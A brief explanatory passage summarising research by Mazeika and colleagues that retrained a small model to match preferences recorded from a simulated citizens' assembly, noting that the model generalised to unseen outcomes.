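Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences. They simulated an assembly of citizens, recorded which outcomes it favoured, and trained a small model to make the same choices. The model then agreed with the assembly more often, including about outcomes it hadn't seen in training. This didn't require persuading the model that its earlier preferences were unreasonable, though the researchers had to decide whose preferences should replace them.
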